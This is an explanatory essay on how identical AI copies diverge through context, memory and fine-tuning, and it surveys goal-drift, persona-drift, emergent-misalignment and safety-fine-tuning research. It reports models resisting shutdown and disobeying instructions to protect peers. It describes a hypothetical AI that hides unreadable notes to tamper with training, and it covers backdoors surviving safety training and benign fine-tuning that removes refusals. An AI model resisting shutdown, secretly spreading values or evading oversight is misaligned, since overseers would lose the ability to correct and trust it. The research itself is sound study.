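Before this training, the models didn't favour an identical substitute over an unrelated one. In another test, they showed a slight preference for their own deployment, approving a redundant copy of it 15% of the time and almost never approving a copy of an unrelated deployment. The versions that identified with their weights approved copying themselves 53% of the time.

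These results are answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, from a single training run per version, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do with real power over their copies. But they suggest that a small amount of training can change which copies a model counts as itself, and that ordinary models don't have a strong view that they are their weights.

A model's context can also affect what it favours. One part of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) added a line to a model's standing instructions, identifying it either correctly or as a competing model. The model's preferences shifted towards things associated with the identity it was given, such as the chief executive of that model's company. Two exact copies given different identities might therefore favour different companies. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues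 that the same weights could support both the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. If "me" means the character, those two instances are different individuals despite having the same weights.

### Whether instances cooperate

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game much like the one with the metal. Each player receives ten points a round and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. With two players, each point contributed leaves the contributor 0.2 points worse off and the pair 0.6 points better off. The instructions gave some models a shared goal, to prioritise the common good, and others a self-referring one, to maximise their own payoff.

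In the two-player games, Long and Teplica sometimes falsely told a model that it was playing against itself. In the first version, most models contributed less when told this if their instructions favoured the common good, and more if their instructions were selfish. But when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less with either kind of instruction.

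Only the last experiment used real copies, with four instances of the same model in each game. Sonnet 4, instructed to prioritise the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told the other players were also Sonnet 4. Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more when instructed to be selfish, but Llama 4 contributed less under selfish instructions, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. With neutral instructions, four copies of Llama 4 ended up contributing almost nothing, whether or not they were told they were playing with copies. Having the same weights wasn't enough to make these 2025 models cooperate, and telling them about it had no consistent effect.

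When instances favour each other, they may simply be following a local custom. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Favouritism almost vanished when agents saw a history of equal treatment, and reversed when they saw their own group favouring the other side. Instances that had seen each other cooperate might likewise keep cooperating out of custom, with no special concern for copies.

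Tests involving shutdown are also hard to interpret. In an experiment by Palisade Research, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to copies. That would explain why having no backup mattered, but the message also made the shutdown sound more final and drew attention to it, which could have changed the models' behavior too.

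Models sometimes protect other models too. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. They did this even for a model they recognised as uncooperative, though more for cooperative ones. A model that behaves this way might protect its copy without regarding the copy as itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of 533 active agents joined a common effort during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that few declined. More than one model took part, so this is weak evidence about agents with identical weights.

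## How context and memory make identical copies diverge

Suppose an investment firm makes two exact copies of an AI, gives each a portfolio, and instructs both to keep the carbon emissions of the companies they own as low as possible. A year later, one copy owns solar companies and the other owns oil companies. Their weights still match. If the same software runs both and the difference is too large to be chance, it must come from *c*, the text each copy has read.

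The copies may have faced different situations. Perhaps only oil companies were for sale in the second copy's market, and the first copy would have bought them too. Or they may have different beliefs, because the second copy read a false report that the oil companies had started capturing all their carbon. Or they may have different goals. After a year of letters from pensioners asking for higher returns, the second copy may now buy whatever pays best.

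A simple model of choice separates these. Suppose an agent picks the available action *a* with the highest value of

Σₛ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*),

where *b*(*s*) is the probability it gives to the world being in state *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that state. A different situation changes which actions are available, a new belief changes *b*, and a new goal changes *U*.

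A neural network needn't store its beliefs (*b*) and its goal (*U*) separately, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the firm can't tell from the trades alone which of them changed. But the firm can show the second copy that the report was false. If the copy then sells its oil shares, the false belief probably explains the purchase. If it accepts the correction and keeps the shares, its goal has probably changed. This test still assumes that the copy acts sensibly on what it believes, which is a fairly modest assumption.

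### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulation much like the example above. A language model managed a fictional firm's portfolio, with standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each simulated quarter, it received new prices and used tools to buy and sell shares. Over 30 quarters, it also read emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch.

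Arike and colleagues compared how much of its budget each model put into suitable companies with and without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without the pressure and 60% with it got a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added a few sentences saying that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

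In a harder test, the model was told to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then to return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, which took up more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the shares they already had than at choosing new ones.

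Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because the original instruction was too far back in the context. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, suggesting that distance alone doesn't explain most of the drift. They then restored the phase but replaced the model's own part in it with random strings. The models drifted more when the context contained more of these strings. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they find in their context, even a meaningless one, but most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

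### Taking over another agent's history

Those four models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models and told them to maximise profits. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to this goal through 30 quarters of pressure to care about emissions.

Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had it manage the portfolio for the next ten. Several models that had been steady on their own continued the drift. In a separate test without another agent's history, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The experimenters then edited its original instructions to say that it should minimise emissions, without adding a message to announce the change.

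| Model | After taking over GPT-4o-mini's run | After its own goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Switches to the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the assigned goal | Switches to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it imperfectly | Switches to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it imperfectly | Mostly switches to the new goal |
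| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually drifts further | Switches to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Doesn't return reliably | Keeps to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Usually drifts further | Keeps to the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B may have missed the edit, or given more weight to their record of seeking profit than to the new instructions. Either way, an instance with 15 quarters of history did something its current instructions ruled out. A fresh instance with the same weights and instructions, but no history, would presumably have minimised emissions.

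Some of the drift in these scores may not be a change of goal. In another test, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 quarters minimising emissions and then failed to switch properly to profit. The newer models took over ten quarters later, and only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten more quarters. The others generally identified the right goal and put new money into profitable companies, but didn't sell all their old green shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the models to use the whole budget, but it could also be a lapse in skill or a misunderstanding. For example, when GPT-5-mini took over a drifting run, it recovered fully only if the instructions explicitly defined the budget to include shares it already held.

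Following instructions well also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an inherited history. When a user's message directly contradicted the standing instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at resisting drift. Resistance also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models had to put insured patients first while reading messages that urged them to treat the sickest first. After taking over a drifting run under this pressure, every newer model but Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio. They used ten runs per test for the fund and five for the emergency room, so small differences between models don't mean much.

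### Shifts in character during a conversation

A model's behaviour can also change without anyone arguing with it about goals. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant, but the same network can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what they call persona drift, in which a model slips out of the assistant character and behaves in harmful or bizarre ways.

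They looked at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Activations change with the context even though the weights don't. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each character. They then took the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average over the characters:

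**v** = **h**(assistant) − mean of **h**(character).

The result is a direction, **v**, called the Assistant Axis. Projecting the activations of any reply onto **v** measures how assistant-like the model is at that point. The method builds on earlier work on "persona vectors", which are similar directions for individual character traits.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models became more willing to identify as someone else, and larger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. In ordinary conversations, coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings moved them away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.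 Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

Two copies of Llama may therefore behave like different characters after one spends an afternoon helping with code and the other spends it talking to someone in despair. The axis measures resemblance to a character rather than values, and a model can change its style of speech and still refuse to help with a robbery. But when the model encouraged a suicidal user, more than its style had changed, because the assistant's training is meant to prevent exactly that kind of failure. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

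### What persistent memory adds

Without persistent memory, these effects end with the conversation, because the next one begins with an empty context. An agent with persistent memory carries some of them forward, because its software retrieves stored notes and adds them to the context. If *m* is the stored memory and *q* is a new request, then

*c* = instructions + retrieve(*m*, *q*) + *q*,

and after the agent takes action *a*, the memory becomes *m*′ = write(*m*, *c*, *a*).

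What an instance remembers affects what it does, which affects what it stores next. Suppose an office assistant accurately notes, "Dana was annoyed when I asked for confirmation", but leaves out that Dana had already confirmed twice. A month later, Dana asks it to clear out some old files. The software retrieves the note because it mentions Dana, and the assistant deletes the files without checking. A second copy with the same weights and instructions that had never met Dana would have asked first.

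Retrieval also leaves a recognisable pattern in an agent's behaviour. In a 2025 comment on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), a reader argued that ChatGPT's new memory feature used retrieval, since ChatGPT either recalled something from an earlier conversation or didn't. The reader would have expected fuzzier recall, with traces of all recent conversations, if OpenAI had been retraining the weights for each user.

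OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, uses text files to store much of what distinguishes one agent from another. One describes the agent's personality, another sets its operating rules, and others hold its memory. When a session gets too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nine of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

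The average length of an agent's posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words when only the personality file changed, and from 92 to 216 when only the model changed. By this measure, agents with identical weights and different files diverged more than agents with different weights and the same files. This is less surprising given that one file included an instruction to speak rarely.

Wilson and colleagues also varied the agents' autonomy and memory, which had smaller effects on length. Among the agents that had to check every action against safety and accuracy rules, the one without memory took part in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Among the agents free to use their own judgement, the one without memory took part in 5 and the one with memory in 8. Each condition had only one agent, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The study measured style and range of topics,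 so it doesn't show whether the agents' values differed.

### Beliefs that change what the same values recommend

Herd argues that memory lets an AI's effective alignment change while it is in use. An agent that works out how to do something should remember the answer, since working it out again takes time and might fail. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to give agents memory. But an agent that can remember which folder its reports go in can also remember its conclusions about whom it should help.

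Herd imagines an AI that developers have trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. After some thought, it concludes that certain animals or AIs are people too, and stores this conclusion. From then on, it applies the same values to a much larger group. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

The child already cared about animals and learned a fact, so that case is fairly clear. The AI's case is harder, because no experiment will establish whether an octopus is a person. A developer could correct a false report about an oil company, but it is unclear what would count as a correction here. If the AI's value is "don't harm people", then changing who counts as a person changes which outcomes the AI favours, even though the wording of the value stays the same. Herd's example therefore seems to lie somewhere between a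 change of belief and a change of value.

Herd also suggests that an agent that keeps reflecting on its values and storing its conclusions might make those values more consistent over time. The values it ends up with could depend on the order in which it considers things, so two exact copies could settle on different values. Herd thinks this could be good or bad, and hard to predict.

Herd acknowledged that the evidence was thin. It included reports of ChatGPT instances that called themselves Nova and said they wanted to survive, and of long conversations between models that ended in plans for a revolution. Herd hadn't investigated these reports closely or tried to reproduce them. But researchers could easily test the proposal by giving an agent memory in a text-based virtual world and seeing what beliefs it accumulates.

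### Values that spread through shared memory

If many instances read and write the same memory, a change in one can spread to the rest, so the copies stay similar to each other while they all drift from their original behavior. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how this could go wrong. Suppose an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AIs. It usually does little about this, but once in a while it writes a note, in a form humans can't read, to make future instances care more. Those instances write more notes, and eventually their concern becomes strong enough to motivate secretly tampering with the next model's training.

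Redwood Research argues that some values are especially likely to spread in this way. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on, unlike one that only wants to finish its current task. Developers might miss the problem in tests before release because it would appear only after a long chain of sessions, which would be too expensive to simulate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one session in 10,000 in each round spontaneously adopts an unusual value, and that each affected session's notes affect an average of *R* sessions in the next round. If *R* is 0.9, the affected share levels off at about one session in 1,000. If *R* is 1.1, it passes one in ten after 49 rounds and keeps growing. A small change in how persuasive the notes are, or in how often the software retrieves them, could therefore determine whether the value stays rare or becomes widespread.

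There are reasons to expect *R* to be small for dangerous values. In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, one participant argued that with the weights fixed, even a deliberate search would probably fail to find text that turned a current model into a schemer, meaning an AI that pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing other aims. The participant added that notes encouraging shortcuts or sloppy work would spread faster than notes encouraging patient plotting. The reply was that an agent in use works on projects that continue after each session, so it would think about its long-term influence more naturally in use than in training.

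The objection seems strong for memories in plain text and weaker for stored activations or other formats that people can't read. Its author accepted that the problem might be worse with other kinds of memory. Redwood Research itself calls the risk speculative and says nobody has seen a clear example.

### Restoring the instructions but not the memory

An operator who dislikes how an agent has changed may restore its old instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether this works. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which exchanges to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory in place.

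A stronger model scored the agent's answers to five awkward work problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. One score measured how strongly each answer showed the quick, decisive style.

| Description | Memory | Score for the quick, decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | From the edited period | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From the edited period | 5.4 |

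The edit raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (about 68%) remained after Tallam restored the description. Anyone who checked only the description would have missed the remaining change.

Tallam calls this preliminary because it used one family of models, five problems and an AI judge. It is also unclear whether the memory changed the agent's values or only gave it new information. The stored exchanges recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, and an agent that had always tried to suit its users might speed up after reading them without any change in its values.

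A follow-up pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this problem by using a fixed memory of 50 questions and answers about software, unrelated to the ten test problems. Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the original agent's answer, instead of using a judge. When Tallam restored the description but kept the memory, the answers were on average almost 80% as far from the original agent's as they had been with the edited description and the memory.

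Tallam warns against reading too much into this. For GPT-4o-mini, the answers were at a distance of 0.153 with the edited description and no memory, and 0.149 with the restored description and memory. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. Almost any change to the context might move answers this far. Distance also doesn't show direction, so the answers may have differed from the originals without resembling those from the edited period. For example, the memory consisted of short answers, and GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 575 characters after the restoration, compared with 1,580 originally.

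Neither experiment both restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam points out that when a service keeps nothing between requests, doing both sends the network exactly the same input as at the start. The original behaviour must then return, apart from random variation between runs. Tallam plans a more informative comparison that replaces the memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

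### Exchanging the memories

If two supposedly identical copies behave differently, a tester can look for the cause by swapping their memories. Suppose copy A acts without asking permission in 20% of ambiguous cases and copy B in 70%. The tester gives each copy the other's memory, then presents the same cases again.

| A after the exchange | B after the exchange | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
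| 70% | 20% | In the memories |
| 20% | 70% | In the weights, or in how the software runs them |
| 45% | 45% | Partly in each |

If the behaviour moves with the memory, the divergence lies outside the weights, and clearing the memory removes it. If the behaviour stays with the same copy, the two copies may not be exact. One may have been updating its weights during use, or their servers may use different settings.

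The test works only if the tester swaps everything that carries over between sessions, including summaries, personality files and shared documents. The software must also stop writing new memories, or the copies will change during the test. The tester also needs many cases, because answers vary between runs anyway.

Clearing an agent's memory doesn't undo what it has already done. Redwood Research notes in a post that shared codebases and workplace chats can serve as long-term memory, since later instances read what earlier ones left there. A reader of the post asked whether humans could serve the same purpose. A user can do so by telling each new instance what the last one believed.

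Arike and colleagues did something similar with two different models, giving each the other's trading history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run than when it continued its own. Claude never bought unsuitable shares after its own runs but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. But a large gap between the models remained, and most of the individual changes weren't statistically significant. The behaviour seems to have depended partly on the history and partly on the weights. How easily a history sways a model is also a disposition, so an exact copy shares it.

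### Whether this is a change of values

If values depend on a system's dispositions in every possible context, then two exact copies have the same values whatever they have read. Each would act as the other does if it had the other's memory. A tester sees this when the two copies' memories are swapped and their behaviour swaps too.

But nobody works with an AI in every possible context. A user deals with one running agent that has a particular memory *m*. That agent's dispositions are

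P*ₘ*(*a* | *c*) = P(*a* | *w*, *m* + *c*),

and V, the rule that turns dispositions into values, may return different values for two agents with different memories. A developer who wants to know how a fresh instance will behave should apply V to P. A user who wants to know what to expect from an agent that has been running for a year should apply it to P*ₘ*.

The goal-drift experiments provide less evidence of changed values than their name suggests, even for a single agent. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from instructions, and say their results may not carry over to goals a model acquired in training. An AI whose deeper value is to do what people ask will pursue different goals for different people, as a lawyer does for different clients. Arike and colleagues also found that messages were most effective at causing drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or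 honesty, which developers train these models to care about. A model that gave up its emissions target to help pensioners may have been acting on its trained values.

The difficult case is an agent whose memory is never cleared, and whose new preference shows up in unrelated tasks and persists after its factual mistakes are corrected. It seems accurate to say that the agent's values have changed but those of the weights haven't. The agent would behave differently without its memory, but so would people, and we don't usually think that amnesia reveals what someone really values.

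Someone who wants to preserve that agent's values would therefore need to copy its memory as well as its weights. The memory is also a file, so they can copy it exactly without knowing which parts matter. The new copy would start with the agent's current values, although the two could begin to diverge again with their next conversations.

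## How fine-tuning and continued learning change values

An operator who dislikes what an agent has picked up from its memory can restore the original dispositions by clearing the memory. Training is harder to reverse because it changes the same weights that produce the rest of the network's behavior, so the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights to undo it. The operator can keep both the new skill and the old values only if the training happens to leave those values unchanged, which ordinary training isn't designed to do.

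Most training proceeds by small steps called gradient updates. Each starts from the loss, *L*, which is the network's error on some examples. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇*L*, and each step moves the weights a little way against it:

*w*′ = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

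Now take a behaviour that the examples don't cover, such as refusing to help plan a robbery, and let *f* be the logarithm of its probability. A small step changes *f* by about

Δ*f* ≈ −η ∇*f* · ∇*L*.

The dot product comes from multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. For example, a developer might be training a network with just two weights to write better code. If the slopes of the coding loss are −3 and 1, and those of *f* are −2 and 1, the dot product is 6 + 1 = 7. If η is 0.01, each step lowers *f* by 0.07. Ten such steps roughly halve the probability of refusing, even though no training example mentioned a robbery. If the slopes of *f* had been 1 and 3, the products would have cancelled and the network would have kept refusing.

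The sum can be nonzero because coding and refusing share weights in real networks. The loss has no term that measures changes in refusals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow training shifted a model's activations on its training prompts and on unrelated prompts. The shifts were similar, with moderate to high overlap.

### Emergent misalignment

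In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when they asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

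Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts, counting a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice produced misalignment in every field, while training on correct advice didn't. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

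The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that general badness is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learned to imitate many characters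 during its initial training on human writing. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making bad car advice more likely, but it also affects what the model says about unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

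This looks more like a change of values than a loss of skill. The models can still write a coherent list of ways to make money, but they put different things on it. The change resembles the persona drift Lu and colleagues saw within conversations, except that the new character is present from the start of every conversation.

A model's original tendencies may still survive fine-tuning that changes its behavior. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations along a direction for honesty that they had extracted from the original model. One version of this raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above where it started, and cut the misaligned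 rate to 24.2%. The training evidently changed how much the network's knowledge of honesty affected its answers, without erasing that knowledge.

### How reliable the effect is

The size of the effect varies a lot with the training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. This rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and to between 20% and 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice. Training on good answers in the same fields never raised the rate above 1.4%.

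Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. A behaviour that went from 20% to 60% of answers would score 0.5. The models' average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

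Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method may have applied to less of its network. But the two newest models had the lowest scores, which is mildly encouraging.

The comparison also showed that the usual test, eight questions from the original experiment, can miss changes in a model's behavior. Models trained on wrong mathematics averaged zero on it, even though their deception score had risen by 0.31.

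It is unclear how permanent the damage is. Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code model with 35 small training steps on secure code, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments that at first seemed to show an equally quick recovery, but much of that recovery depended on a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. This brittleness is a reason to distrust any particular percentage, but it doesn't reassure someone trying to keep values fixed, because small details of the data can decide the outcome.

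### Losing refusals to harmless data

Companies that fine-tune a model are more likely to use ordinary examples of the work they want done than thousands of sabotaged answers, but ordinary examples can also weaken safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo was greater in some categories of harm than in others.

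A later review in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the same result for school mathematics problems. It also reports work suggesting that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting do the most harm. The gradient formula may explain this, because an example's effect on safety depends on whether its gradients align with those of harmful compliance, which a person can't see by reading the example. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues searched for harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones, and found that training on them degraded safety.

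*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why fine-tuning so easily removes a model's refusals. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a model's caution consists largely of starting with "I can't help with that", a thousand examples that start by answering the question might be enough to remove it. Other explanations are that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuned networks tend to revert towards what they learned from their much larger original training data.

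A model can lose the habit of refusing harmful requests without coming to favour harm. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse such requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it didn't show the general malice of models trained on bad advice. When the researchers trained it on bad advice too, it became broadly misaligned, much like the standard version. This distinction matters for deciding whether a model's values have changed or only when it acts on them.

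### Dispositions that survive training

Some dispositions are hard to remove even when developers try. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training. The gradient formula also helps explain this. If the trigger phrase never appears in the training examples, the loss doesn't penalize the model's response to it. Spillover might still weaken the backdoor, but only by chance.

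Attempts to repair a model can fail in the same way. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that after some treatments for emergent misalignment, a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when the context contains certain cues. So training can change dispositions the developer wanted to keep and fail to change others the developer wanted to remove. Both happen because the loss covers only the training examples.

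The training method also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model imitates answers written by someone else. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's old abilities nearly intact, while supervised training damaged them substantially.

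Their explanation is that there are many ways to succeed at a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a puzzle by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 1%. Reinforcement learning rewards both, but A occurs thirty times as often, so the model will probably end up using A. Supervised training on an expert's solutions could force the model to use B, which would require a much larger change.

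Shenfeld and colleagues measured that change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They found that the divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot elsewhere. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that classified images, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting less consistently. For the small network, they could also calculate which correct answers were closest to its existing behaviour. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the answers used in training than on the algorithm.

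These experiments measured abilities such as common-sense reasoning and programming, so applying their results to values is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning can damage values when the reward is bad, as it did when Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong advice. It doesn't always protect abilities either. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports severe forgetting in some settings with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

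### Holding behaviour in place without reading it

Several techniques can help preserve a model's old behaviour during training without anyone having to specify it. One is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. The old behaviours then contribute to the loss, so training is less likely to take steps that damage them. Replay protects the behaviours that the old examples exercise, so a poor choice of examples can leave others unprotected.

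Another way is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. In the common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on to each large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while the two thin grids of a rank-32 add-on have 262,144 in total, or 1.6% as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this method to putting a sticky note in a cookbook.

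A small add-on can still change behaviour a great deal. Most of the open-weight experiments on emergent misalignment used LoRA, and Wang and colleagues cite one that produced the effect with a rank-1 add-on to a single grid of weights. Because the original weights are frozen, removing the add-on restores them bit for bit, along with all the original values, but it also removes the new skill.

The third technique penalises distance from the original model. Its usual form in reinforcement learning is worth working through, because it shows exactly what the penalty preserves. For a single context, let π₀(*a*) be the original model's probability of taking action *a*, π(*a*) the new model's, and *r*(*a*) the reward. Training tries to maximise

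*J*(π) = E[*r*(*a*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the first term is the average reward under π, and

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)).

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much reward the new model must gain to justify moving away from the old one. The best possible π is

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) e^(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives *r*(*a*) = β ln(π\*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting that back into the objective turns it into

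*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π and the second is never positive, so their sum is largest when the new model matches π\*, which makes the second term zero.

Suppose the original model takes some action 1% of the time, and this action earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The solution multiplies the action's odds by e^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability of the action |
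|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 |

The formula keeps the original model's preferences between actions with equal rewards, including preferences nobody measured or mentioned. For example, if the original model explained a solution politely three times as often as curtly, and the reward ignores manners, the new model should do the same.

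When the rewards differ, though, the formula doesn't distinguish skills from values. The action in the table could be a clever method of solving equations or a lie that pleases the user. At β = 0.1, either one goes from rare to nearly universal. Raising β to 0.5 holds both back equally.

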